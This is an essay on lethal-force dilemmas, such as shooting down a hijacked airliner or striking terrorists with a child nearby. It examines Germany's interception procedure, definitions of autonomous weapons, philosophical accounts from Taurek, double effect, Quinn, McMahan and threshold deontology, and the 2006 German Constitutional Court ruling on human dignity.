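# Shooting Down a Hijacked Airliner and Other Lethal-Force Dilemmas: Could and Should a Machine Decide?

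## The hijacked airliner and what it would mean for a machine to decide

Governments can sometimes protect one group of innocent people only by killing another. The best-known example is a passenger plane that hijackers intend to crash into a building or a crowd. An air force can shoot the plane down before it arrives, but this will kill everyone aboard. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, legislators, courts, philosophers and air forces have argued about who, if anyone, may give the order to shoot. Weapons that find and fire at targets without a person's command already exist, and armed forces already use software to help choose what to strike. Because a hijacking also leaves very little time to decide, there is now the question of whether a machine could make this decision and whether it should be allowed to.

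### Two cases

In the airliner case, hijackers have taken over a plane with 150 innocent people aboard and are flying it towards a target ten minutes away, where the crash would kill an expected 1,000 people. Air forces use the term "renegade aircraft" for a civil aircraft controlled by people who mean to use it as a weapon.

If the hijackers succeed, 1,150 innocent people die. If the air force fires in time, 150 die, plus anyone the wreckage hits. The passengers die either way, assuming everyone has understood the situation correctly, and that assumption matters a great deal. The figure of 1,000 is also an expected number of deaths, so it could mean that 1,000 people will almost certainly die or that there is a one in ten chance that 10,000 will.

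Many Germans know the problem from Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down a plane with 164 people aboard to save 70,000 in a football stadium. The audience votes on the pilot's guilt, and most audiences acquit, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Shooting down a hijacked plane to prevent worse*. In the play, about 427 people are saved for each one killed, compared with about seven in the airliner case.

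The strike case is a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing an attack. A child is inside the blast zone.

The passengers and the child are both innocent shields, because they pose no threat but nobody can destroy the threat and spare them. The cases differ in other ways. Better aim couldn't spare the passengers, who are inside the weapon, but a smaller warhead or an hour's wait might spare the child, who is beside the target. The passengers will probably die in ten minutes whatever the air force does, while the child will survive if nobody fires. The plane is also already on its way, while the terrorists are still preparing.

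Both cases are moral dilemmas in the sense that every available act breaks a serious norm. Firing kills innocent people, while holding fire abandons other innocent people whom the state has a duty to protect. Some philosophers reserve the word "dilemma" for situations where every act is wrong, all things considered. In the weaker sense used here, one of the acts may still be permissible, or even required, despite the norm it breaks.

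Whether a dilemma exists also depends on what else one could do. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 February 2006* describes how, in January 2003, an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower unless he could make a phone call to the United States. Police cleared the city centre, the authorities granted the call, and he landed, so nobody had to choose between lives. The airliner dilemma arises once such options have run out, and air forces have a long procedure for checking whether they have.

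### From a lost radio call to an order to fire

Germany has published an unusual amount about its procedure, which usually begins when a civilian air traffic controller loses radio contact with a plane. The cause is often trivial. *Airspace Security*, an account by the German armed forces, gives the example of a pilot who swapped two digits of a radio frequency. The controllers try to restore contact for at most five minutes before their watch supervisor passes the case to the National Air Security Center on the Lower Rhine, where staff from the air force, the federal police, civil protection and air traffic control work side by side. A NATO air operations centre decides whether to send up fighters. German fighters take off in such cases once or twice a month.

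According to NATO's *What happens during an air interception?* (2024), pilots on alert have 15 minutes to get into their jets and take off. The whole airliner case lasts less than that, so fighters must already be beside the plane, or a missile battery on the ground must have it in range, and most of the interception procedure must already be done.

A military controller on the ground guides the fighters to the plane, and their pilots fly close enough to look at it and signal visually to the crew. Often they find a civilian plane with a faulty radio. Under *GM2 SERA.11015 Interception*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, intercepting pilots must know that the other crew may be dealing with a technical emergency or with "unlawful interference", which includes hijacking.

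If the radio silence looks suspicious, NATO or the National Air Security Center classifies the plane as a suspected renegade, and command of the fighters passes from NATO to Germany. The classification can come before or after the visual check, and it can be a false positive, meaning that the plane is harmless. One March, an Indian airliner bound for London lost radio contact over Romania. Hungarian fighter pilots reported that contact was back but that they could not see into the cockpit. NATO's operations centre still classified the plane as a suspected renegade, because the silence had lasted so long and nobody had seen who was flying. German nuclear power plants began partial evacuations. The plane, which had never left its planned route, landed at Heathrow on schedule.

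Under Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005, the armed forces first had to check a suspect aircraft and try to warn and divert it. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots, and they had to choose whichever measure would probably do the least harm. They could fire on the aircraft only if the circumstances compelled the assumption that someone meant to use it against human lives, and only if nothing else would avert the danger. The air force's chief of staff had to keep the defence minister informed. Only the minister, or the cabinet member standing in, could give the order, which a pilot would then have carried out. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power to fire in 2006, so the German procedure now stops short of that step. Some other European states have kept such a power.

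One minister makes the formal decision at the very end, without seeing the plane. The minister receives a label that someone else has given the plane, based on a radio log and a glance at a cockpit window. A machine that only assigned this label could therefore settle the outcome in practice, even if a human signed the order.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human input. This is close to the base definition that Lundgren and Wood (2026) propose in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* after reviewing many other definitions. They add that the system must be machine-based, because the US Defense Department's formula (a weapon system that can select and engage targets once activated), read literally, would include attack dogs and even soldiers. They also add "if properly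 functioning", so that a weapon is still subject to regulation when it malfunctions.

Some definitions require much more. The British defence ministry used to reserve the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain neither had nor planned any. It is hard to disagree with Lundgren and Wood, who think the ministry designed the definition to support that declaration.

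Diplomats in Geneva have worked towards nearly the same wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on the laws of war. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), still counts a weapon as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told delegates at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But in November the review conference failed to authorise treaty negotiations and gave the experts two more years to draft a text, whose legal force remains open, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

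Even a binding treaty might not cover the airliner case, because the Geneva talks concern armed conflict and German law treated the renegade aircraft as a police matter in which the armed forces could assist. Policing comes under stricter rules than armed conflict. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross points out that human rights law permits force in policing only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and it doubts that autonomous weapons aimed at people could comply.

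### Advice, rules and judgement

Delegation means giving part of a decision to a machine, and how much concern this raises depends on which part. Lundgren and Wood observe that a machine that tracks a target already identified by a person causes much less concern than one that finds the target itself. "Letting a machine decide" can describe three quite different arrangements, and a single chain of decisions may contain all of them.

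A machine might only advise the people who decide. In the airliner case, software could combine the radar track, the radio silence, the flight plan and the fighter pilots' reports, and show the minister an estimate of how likely the plane is to be a renegade, along with the minutes left and the number of people at the probable target. In the strike case, it could pick out the terrorists' vehicle in drone video and estimate who else is nearby. Armed forces already use tools of this second kind. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the Pentagon's Project Maven, which detects and tracks objects in video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora, which reportedly checks that a flagged telephone is at a particular address before it generates an alert. At least one human decision separates the output of such a system from the use of force, so Sari does not count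 it as a weapon. Sometimes, though, the operator only has to confirm the output.

Alternatively, a machine may apply a rule that people have written. For the airliner, a government could set the conditions in advance: the aircraft has been silent for a set number of minutes, has left its flight plan, has ignored warning shots and has come within a set distance of a listed site. The weapon fires when the sensors show that every condition is met. For the strike, the rule would have to account for bystanders, perhaps by allowing a launch only if the sensors count no more than *n* civilians in the blast zone. If *n* is zero, the rule prevents a launch as long as the sensors detect the child. Setting *n* at one would allow the launch, and whoever wrote the rule would have accepted this death months earlier, without knowing that the bystander would be a child.

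Existing autonomous weapons mostly follow rules. According to Sari, the usual assumption is that they match sensor data against a profile supplied by their operators and do not define their own target sets. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980, searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at incoming threats, then checks the result, without operator input during the engagement.

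In the remaining arrangement, the machine decides by its own judgement, without a human rule that fixes the answer. It receives the evidence and a general aim, such as protecting innocent life. It must then decide whether a 70 per cent probability that the plane is a renegade is high enough, how much weight to give the passengers' lives if they have only minutes left, and whether to wait two more minutes in case they retake the cockpit. In the strike case, it would decide whether to wait for the child to leave and what to do if the child stays.

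"Judgement" here refers only to what the machine does in the chain of decision, not to any inner life. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a philosophically or legally relevant way. According to *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, weapons with anything like moral agency do not yet exist. Both claims may be right, but a general-purpose language model can still give a reasoned verdict on the airliner case to anyone who types it in. A government that wanted to connect such a verdict to a missile battery would not need a machine with moral agency to do so.

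The definition of an autonomous weapon system excludes machines that only advise, but it includes both weapons that apply a rule and weapons that judge for themselves. Ethically, the difference between these two kinds of weapon matters at least as much as whether a machine fits the definition, because a person has already decided whose deaths to accept when a weapon applies a rule, while nobody may have decided this when the weapon makes its own judgement.

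### What machines already do

No public evidence shows that any state has let a machine decide whether to shoot down a passenger airliner. People act at every step of the German procedure, and Sari finds that no existing system automates all of target selection. The evidence is limited because states keep parts of their air defence procedures secret.

Automated defence against missiles, rockets and drones, by contrast, is routine. More than twenty states besides the United States have adopted the Phalanx, and Israel relies on its Iron Dome interceptors. A person may be able to intervene, but according to *Warfare* people cannot match the machine's monitoring and reactions. These systems have so far fired mainly at enemy missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, although Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Incoming missiles and drones have nobody aboard,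 so the German parliament had no passengers to consider when it voted in February 2026 to let the armed forces shoot down drones more freely (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026).

The step from a missile to an airliner is larger than it may look on a radar screen. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, from civilian objects that become targets through their use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to carrying civilians before the strike arrives. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, but the experts had removed that limit from their draft by the summer of 2026. A hijacked airliner is like the bus, because it is a weapon only because of who controls it. If the passengers overpower the hijackers, or if there were never any hijackers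 and the radio has failed, the radar return can look the same.

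## When killing innocent people to save others can be permitted

Suppose the facts are no longer in doubt. The fighter pilots have seen armed men in the cockpit, the hijackers have announced their target over the radio, and only a missile will stop them. The minister still has to decide whether it is permissible to kill 150 passengers to save 1,000 people on the ground. Philosophers disagree about both the answer and which considerations matter. Some consider only the number of deaths, while others ask what the person who fires intends, what the victims have done, or whether the person who fires acts for the state.

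### Counting lives

The simplest argument for firing has three premises:

1. Every innocent death is equally bad, and more of them are worse.
2. Anyone who cannot prevent all the deaths ought to choose the outcome with the fewest.
3. Firing leads to 150 innocent deaths, and holding fire leads to 1,150.

On the consequentialist view, only the outcomes of an act make it right or wrong. The minister therefore ought to fire. In the strike case, the same reasoning supports a launch if the terrorists' attack would kill more than one innocent person and nothing less harmful would stop it.

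Most critics reject the second premise, because it would also require a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and share the organs among five dying ones. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected the first. He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks whom they are worse for. David's death is worse for David. Taurek argues that each of the five would lose one life, and that this loss is no greater because four others die too, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, even if there were fifty people instead of five.

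He also has an argument about what people may do for themselves and for each other:

1. If the drug were David's own, he could permissibly keep it and let the five strangers die.
2. If David may choose his own survival, then anyone without special obligations to the others may choose it for him.
3. So nobody, special obligations apart, has a duty to save the five.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the step from what David may do to what everyone else may do. Suppose one can save either a stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek thinks that the second stranger could permissibly save his own arm, and infers that a third party could permissibly save it too. Parfit asks whether a difference between the two choosers might undermine this inference. An obvious difference is that the second stranger would lose his own arm by saving the other's life, while the third party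 would lose nothing. Permission to protect oneself rather than someone else need not extend to a third party. This defeats Taurek's argument about permission but leaves open whom five deaths are worse for.

Few philosophers fully accept Taurek's scepticism about numbers. Cohen writes in *Don't Count on Taurek* that even many who reject consequentialism think it goes too far.

The drug case is also about whom to rescue, whereas the minister and the missile crew would be killing people. Taurek firmly distinguishes the two, saying that the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug. His view therefore does not permit anyone to kill the child in the strike case, however many people the terrorists threaten. Its implication for the airliner is less clear, because he compares what each person would lose, and a passenger who is doomed anyway might lose only ten minutes of life.

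Taurek allows numbers to count for one kind of official. In his example, a Coast Guard captain can evacuate either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people at the south end. The ship belongs to all the islanders, who could have agreed in advance to send it to the larger group, since none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. The captain therefore owes it to them to sail north, and this duty doesn't depend on anyone believing that it is better for the few to die than the many.

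People who sometimes fly and sometimes work in tall buildings might accept a policy of shooting down hijacked planes for the same reason. A machine that applies a rule would suit such an agreement, because people settle the rule before anyone knows who will be aboard. But Taurek points out that islanders who always live in the south have no such reason to agree, and airline crews are in a similar position. Also, the captain who sails north to rescue the larger group kills nobody, and agreeing that others may be rescued first is a much smaller concession than agreeing that the state may kill you.

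### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect lets numbers count, but only if the deaths come about in the right way. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that people may defend themselves with force that kills an attacker, provided they intend to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional versions, which come to much the same four conditions:

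1. The act itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and merely foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require the agent to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The usual illustration compares two pilots who kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber kills them to frighten the enemy into surrender. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The doctrine condemns the first and may permit the second.

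The German theologian Beestermöller (2005), in *Ist im Krieg gegen Terrorismus alles erlaubt?*, discusses a case very like the strike. A terrorist can be stopped only by blowing him up, and although the attackers use as little explosive as they can, they know that splinters will kill a child playing nearby. Beestermöller thinks the doctrine permits this. The child's death does nothing to stop the terrorist, and the plan would work just as well if the child ran away. The fourth condition depends on how many people the terrorist would have killed. The duty to minimise harm may be the hardest to meet in practice, because if any milder option would spare the child, launching now is wrong even if it saves hundreds.

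In the airliner case, no milder measure is left, and 1,000 lives are at stake. Shooting down the plane would raise no difficulty if only terrorists were aboard. Taferner's *Combating Terrorism at the Expense of Innocent People* treats that as ordinary self-defence under Austrian law. An air force would also shoot down an empty plane heading for the same building, for the same reason, and the mission would still succeed if every passenger survived the crash. On this reasoning, the passengers' deaths are not a means to anything, and the doctrine permits the minister to fire.

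Beestermöller disagrees. He grants that the passengers' deaths do not cause the rescue, that firing would save many people, and that those responsible would regret the deaths. But he argues that shooting down the plane kills terrorists and passengers indiscriminately in a single act, so the passengers' deaths are part of its one effect rather than a side effect. He compares it to blowing up a house with its residents inside because soldiers are hiding in the cellar.

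Beestermöller's verdict depends heavily on where the victim is. If the child climbs into the terrorists' car just before the strike, what was permissible a moment ago now seems to be forbidden, even though the attackers have the same aim, use the same missile and kill the same people. It is hard to see why a few metres should matter so much. Still, he has found a real weakness in the doctrine, because there is no settled way to distinguish a means from a side effect.

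### The problem of closeness

People can describe their own aims narrowly enough to exclude the deaths they cause. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a party of cavers trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might argue that they intend only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresee that he will die. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes the passage, in which Foot calls a doctrine that allowed this excuse ridiculous. Jonathan Bennett gave a similar excuse for the terror bomber, who could say that he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so their actual deaths are not part of his plan.

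McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that if agents intend only what they strictly need, the doctrine will permit almost anything. The traditional remedy is to treat a harm as intended if it is very close to what the agent aims at, but nobody has managed to say how close it must be.

A minister who claims to have intended only to destroy the aircraft may sound like the cavers, but the cavers' plan requires something to happen to the man's body. The minister's plan does not require anything to happen to the passengers, even though they are close to the target. That is a good reason to classify their deaths as a side effect, but not a conclusive one. Breaking up an airliner in mid-air kills the people inside as surely as dynamite kills the man in the cave, and some people will think that this certainty is what matters.

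Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to do without closeness. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement is useful. If it harms them, he called this harmful direct agency, and he called other harmful agency indirect. The terror bomber wants bombs to explode among civilians, and this makes the bombing direct agency whether or not the bomber strictly intends anyone to die. Quinn's argument runs roughly as follows:

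1. People should serve someone else's goal at the cost of their life, body or freedom only if they agree to it.
2. Direct agency treats its victims as if they were available for the agent's purposes, and indirect agency does not.
3. So harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency.

He also distinguished two kinds of direct agency. In the first, the agent benefits from the victim's presence, as a terror bomber does because he needs victims to spread fear. In the second, the agent wants to remove an obstacle that the victim presents, as in the case of the cavers, who would have been better off if the fat man had not been there. Philosophers now call the first kind of killing exploitative or opportunistic and the second eliminative. According to the philosopher Alec Walen, the standard view is that eliminative killing is easier to justify.

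The passengers fit neither description. The air force gains nothing from their presence, though the hijackers may hope it will deter an attack. The passengers are not a physical obstacle either, since the plane would keep flying without them. They only make it harder to justify firing. *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan, 2018) uses Gerhard Øverland's term "moral obstacle" for people in this position. The child in the blast zone is also a moral obstacle. Both shots are therefore indirect agency on Quinn's account. They still need a justification, but a weaker one than terror bombing would.

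Fischer and colleagues doubt that the distinction matters this much. In one of their examples, someone sends the unsuspecting Mary to carry a bomb away from some valuable books, and it kills her. In another, the same person moves the bomb to the table where Mary is working and runs. Quinn's account classes the first as direct agency and the second as indirect, which implies that the second is easier to justify, but that seems wrong. Mary has agreed to nothing in either case, and neither have the passengers or the child. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that people can do some apparently permissible things for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable.

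McMahan proposes a revised definition. Roughly, an act counts as direct agency if the agent intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect is enough to cause that person serious harm. The terror bomber's act qualifies because he intends bombs to land on civilians and believes they will cause serious harm, so there is no need to debate whether he intends the civilians to die or only to seem dead. The strike does not qualify, because the attackers intend no effect on the child. In the airliner case, however, the problem of closeness returns, because the answer depends on whether the break-up of an aircraft is an effect on the people sitting in it. If it is, the minister intends something that will certainly kill them.

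All these tests depend on what an agent intends, which makes them harder to apply when a machine is involved. If the machine only advises, the relevant intentions are the minister's. If it applies a rule, one can look to the intentions of the people who wrote the rule. If it judges for itself, there may be no intention to examine, even if programmers can make it follow the four conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, hold that intentions matter for judging how someone deliberated but do not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. On their view, a machine's intentions, if it has any, do not affect whether it may fire.

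### Trolleys, surgeons and shields

Foot introduced another case in 1967, in which the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto a track with one. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Foot explained the difference by ranking the duty not to harm above the duty to help. The driver will kill someone either way, so he should kill fewer people, while the surgeon can avoid killing anyone.

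Judith Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, but many people still think it permissible to turn the tram, so Foot's explanation cannot be complete. In 1985 Thomson pointed out that the bystander diverts an existing threat, while the surgeon creates a new one. In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that it is impermissible for the bystander to turn the tram.

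The air force is in the bystander's position, since it kills nobody by holding fire. But firing a missile creates a new threat instead of diverting the existing one. Jamming the plane's controls so that it crashes into a village would be more like turning the tram. Still, the air force does not need the passengers to achieve its aim, whereas the surgeon needs the victim's organs. In the closest tram case, the tram has a passenger and the bystander can stop it only by blowing it up. The standard cases do not establish whether this would be permissible.

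Trolley cases also leave out the duties that come with particular roles. The Stanford entry notes that the bystander has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, while a self-driving car may owe different things to its occupants, other drivers and pedestrians. The entry therefore argues that such abstract cases may not yield judgements reliable enough to guide programmers. The same caution applies to an air force, whose job is to protect people.

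In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick discussed a case closer to the airliner. Aggressors strap innocent people to the front of their tanks, so that nobody can hit the tanks without hitting the people. Nozick called these people innocent shields of threats. He distinguished them from innocent threats, such as a person thrown down a well who will crush the man at the bottom. The airliner's passengers are shields, though a pilot whom the hijackers force to fly the plane would be closer to an innocent threat. Nozick asked whether one may knowingly injure a shield and whether the shield may fight back, but he did not answer either question.

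McMahan considers three variants, adapted from Amir Saemi and Philip Atkins, in which a murderer is about to kill a victim who has a gun. In the first, an innocent bystander stands behind the murderer, and the victim's bullet will pass through the murderer and kill the bystander. In the second, the bystander stands in front of the murderer, and the bullet must go through her first. In the third, the gun is so weak that the victim must first shoot the bystander out of the way and then shoot the murderer. The airliner case is most like the first variant, because breaking up the plane with a missile saves the people on the ground, and the passengers die as a further result.

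Even so, McMahan does not think that self-defence justifies killing her to save one person. His reasoning turns on liability. In this debate, people are liable to be killed if they have lost their right not to be, usually because they are responsible for a wrongful threat. Applied to the plane, the argument is this:

1. Killing people who are not liable is permissible only as the lesser evil, which means that it must prevent a sufficiently greater harm.
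2. The hijackers are liable, but the passengers have done nothing to lose their rights.
3. So the right to defend people against the hijackers does not by itself permit anyone to kill the passengers.
4. Shooting down the plane is therefore permissible only if the deaths of 1,000 people are a sufficiently greater evil than the deaths of 150.

The same holds for the child. This framing is the most convincing for both cases because it explains why the plane can be a legitimate target even though the people inside are not. It does not specify how much greater the harm must be.

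### How many lives are enough

Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold up to a point and then give way. The *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* quotes a typical statement of it, that "in rare circumstances, considerations of consequences override constraints on action". Its premises are:

1. There is a constraint against killing innocent people, which holds even when killing them would have the better outcome.
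2. The constraint is not absolute, and it gives way when enough is at stake.
3. Enough is at stake only when the deaths prevented exceed *k* times the deaths caused.

The threshold weight, *k*, is the number of deaths one must prevent for each death one causes. If *k* is 1, the rule amounts to counting lives. If *k* is infinite, the constraint is absolute, as it is for Beestermöller.

In the airliner case, firing would save about 6.7 people for each passenger killed (1,000 divided by 150), so the minister may fire if *k* is 5 but not if it is 10. In the strike case, a *k* of 10 permits the launch if the attack would kill more than ten people. At that ratio, a commander may kill one child to save 20 people, but the minister may not kill 150 passengers to save 1,000. This can look odd, because firing at the plane would save far more people on balance. A defender of the ratio can reply that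 each person killed is owed a justification, and that saving 20 people per victim is a better justification than saving fewer than seven.

The value of *k* could also depend on how the victims die. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify but not always wrong, so one could set *k* high for exploitative killing, lower for eliminative killing and lowest for side effects. McMahan describes five people who flee from a murderer across a wobbly bridge, knowing that they will almost certainly shake an innocent hiker to her death. He assumes for the example that this is proportionate. If he is right, *k* is below 5 for side effects, and shooting down the airliner meets the threshold as long as the passengers' deaths are side effects. This is probably the best argument for firing that does not simply count lives, but its estimate of *k* rests on an intuition about the bridge case.

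The standard objection is that any particular *k* is arbitrary. Suppose *k* is 6.6. The minister may then fire if there are 151 passengers, because 6.6 times 151 is just under 1,000, but not if there are 152. A single extra passenger would rule out saving the people on the ground. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who pressed the objection in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000), also pointed out that when the number of people in danger is just short of the threshold, someone could make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. Setting *k* at 1 or infinity is not arbitrary, because each has a principle behind it.

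Michael Moore, who defends thresholds, replies that nobody knows how many stones make a heap, yet heaps exist. Saving two people clearly does not justify killing one, and saving a city may clearly justify it, even if no exact number separates the two cases. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that there is no threshold, but it is less help to someone who has to apply one, since a ratio of 6.7 may well fall in the vague region between the clear cases.

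A machine that applies a rule needs a number that somebody has chosen beforehand, whereas a minister can decide a borderline case without naming one. Lawmakers choose exact numbers in vague areas, such as speed limits and the voting age, and can defend them as reasonable without claiming they are uniquely correct. It is less clear whether being reasonable is enough when the number determines whom the state kills. A machine that judges for itself might never produce an explicit *k*, but anyone who tested it on enough cases could estimate the *k* its verdicts imply.

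### Whether it matters who fires

All the accounts so far, apart from Taurek's remarks on the Coast Guard, treat the person who fires as anyone at all. The criminal law scholar Tatjana Hörnle, in *Hijacked Airplanes*, argues that private people and state officials are in different positions:

1. A private person who shoots down the plane commits a criminal wrong against the passengers, though the law should excuse it.
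2. State officials act to protect other citizens, so the rights of people on the ground to protection stand against the rights of the passengers not to be attacked.
3. Reasoning about rights cannot resolve such a conflict.
4. It is therefore legitimate for officials to save the greater number.

Numbers matter here only to break a deadlock between rights, and a modest majority would apparently be enough. Her argument might also apply to the strike case, since the terrorists' intended victims also have a claim to protection and the child has a claim not to be attacked.

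Hörnle's argument depends largely on whether the two kinds of right are equally strong. Patients in a public hospital also have some claim on the state to keep them alive, but a surgeon employed by the state still may not kill one of them to give the others organs. Hörnle could plausibly answer that the surgeon uses the victim, whereas the air force does not use the passengers. But that answer relies largely on Quinn's distinction, so the fact that an official fires is not enough by itself to justify the shooting.

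Some people have inferred that the state may sacrifice passengers because it may conscript innocent people and send them to war knowing that many will die. Beestermöller (2008), in *Darf der Staat doch Unschuldige opfern?*, points out that a state may conscript only its own citizens, while an airliner usually carries foreigners too. Brown (2007), in *Shooting Down Civilian Aircraft*, thinks that shooting down the plane might be the best thing to do in an extreme case but still be a wrong that the law should punish.

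If Hörnle is right, the standard for officials applies to a weapon that the air force operates. The excuse she offers private people would be hard to extend to whoever writes the weapon's rules, since they have months to think and nobody is about to die in front of them.

The accounts compare as follows, on the assumption that the facts are certain and no milder measure would work:

| Account | Airliner case | Strike case |
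|---|---|---|
| Counting lives | Fire, because 150 innocent people die instead of 1,150 | Fire if the attack would kill more than one innocent person |
| Taurek | Numbers alone create no duty to fire, though an advance agreement might | Numbers do not permit killing the child |
| Double effect, with the passengers' deaths as a side effect | Permissible | Permissible if the attack is grave enough |
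| Double effect, as Beestermöller applies it | Forbidden | Permissible if the attack is grave enough |
| Quinn | Indirect agency, so easier to justify than using the passengers | Indirect agency, so easier to justify than using the child |
| Liability and lesser evil | Permissible only if saving 1,000 sufficiently outweighs killing 150 | Permissible only if the attack would do sufficiently greater harm |
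| Threshold deontology | Permissible if *k* is below about 6.7 | Permissible if the attack would kill more than *k* people |
| Hörnle | Legitimate for officials; a private person does wrong but has an excuse | Probably the same, if the argument extends to this case |

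## Human dignity and the charge of treating people as objects

German constitutional law does not accept Hörnle's conclusion that officials may save the greater number. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane as a last resort. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the whole provision void because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The judges also held that a state which shoots down innocent passengers treats them as mere objects, and that this violates human dignity no matter how many people it saves. Opponents of autonomous weapons make a similar charge against machines that kill, so the judges' exact objection matters.

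### Two reasons for striking down the law

Section 14(3) did not mention passengers, so it covered an aircraft that was empty, carried only hijackers or carried 150 holidaymakers. It also set no minimum number of people in danger on the ground.

Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain filed complaints against the act, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). They flew often, and the judges agreed that they should not have to become victims before they could complain. According to the court, they objected that the act let the minister judge the value of their lives by how many of them there were and how long they probably had left to live.

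The first ground concerned the limits on using the armed forces inside Germany and had little to do with ethics. Germany's federal states are responsible for policing, and the Basic Law, the country's constitution, lets the armed forces help them with natural disasters and especially grave accidents. The judges accepted that a hijacking could count as such an accident even before the crash if disaster was nearly certain. But in 2006 they read the Basic Law as allowing soldiers who help the police to use only the kinds of equipment the police have, which ruled out military weapons. The Basic Law also required the whole cabinet to decide if the danger extended beyond one state, but under the act one minister would usually have decided because time was short.

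That was enough to void the provision. But Lepsius (2006) points out in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that parliament could have removed this obstacle by amending the Basic Law. It cannot remove the protection of human dignity that way. He writes that the Court "decided more than it had to decide", and its additional ruling on dignity has lasted in the philosophical debate.

The second ground depends on a difference between two guarantees. The Basic Law protects life but allows statutes to limit this right. It calls human dignity inviolable and allows no limits at all. The judges' argument runs roughly like this:

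1. A statute may permit the state to take life, but never in a way that violates human dignity.
2. The state violates people's dignity if it treats them as mere objects, meaning that it calls into question their status as persons with rights and a worth of their own.
3. The people aboard a hijacked plane are helpless. They cannot control what the hijackers do, and they cannot escape what the state does.
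4. If the state shoots down the plane, it kills them as a means to save others and decides on its own whether they live.
5. It therefore treats them as mere objects.
6. So no statute may permit the shooting.

German lawyers call the second premise the object formula. The Court had explained it in an earlier case, echoing Immanuel Kant, by saying that each person must always be an end in himself. Since nothing can outweigh dignity, the number of people on the ground does not affect the verdict, whether seven are saved per victim, as in the airliner case, or 427, as in von Schirach's play. The threshold weight, *k*, is infinite, though only for killings that treat someone as an object. Beltran de Felipe and Rodriguez de Santiago (2007), in *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, call this the "absolutization" of dignity.

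Lepsius thinks the judges implicitly separated dignity from life, finding the law unconstitutional because of how it treated the passengers, not because it would kill them. In *Comment*, a reply to Lepsius, Ladiges (2007) objects that the judges expressly based their decision on both guarantees together and cited their earlier abortion rulings, which had linked the two. Ladiges is right about the text, but Lepsius has noticed something important about the argument. The judges saw no violation of dignity in killing the hijackers, so death alone cannot be what violates it.

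### Consent, doom and sacrifice

The judges considered five arguments for allowing the shooting and rejected all of them.

Some lawyers had suggested that passengers consent to the risk when they board. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction", and hardly anyone boarding a plane thinks about being shot down. A more careful version of the argument is that passengers would consent if asked. *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* (Bertram, 2011) quotes at length a passage from *Force and Freedom* in which the philosopher Arthur Ripstein defends the ruling. Ripstein replies that it may be sensible to consent, but that does not mean anyone has. He also thinks the Court would reject the argument even if all its premises were true. That goes further than the judgment, in which the Court denies only that real passengers consent and leaves open what would follow if all 150 radioed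 the ground and asked the air force to fire.

One of Bertram's readers argues the reverse, that holding fire disrespects the passengers because it implies they would let a crowd die to live a few minutes longer. Many passengers would surely not want that, but assuming this of all of them is a guess about their character. It is probably wrong about some, such as a parent with a small child or someone about to break down the cockpit door.

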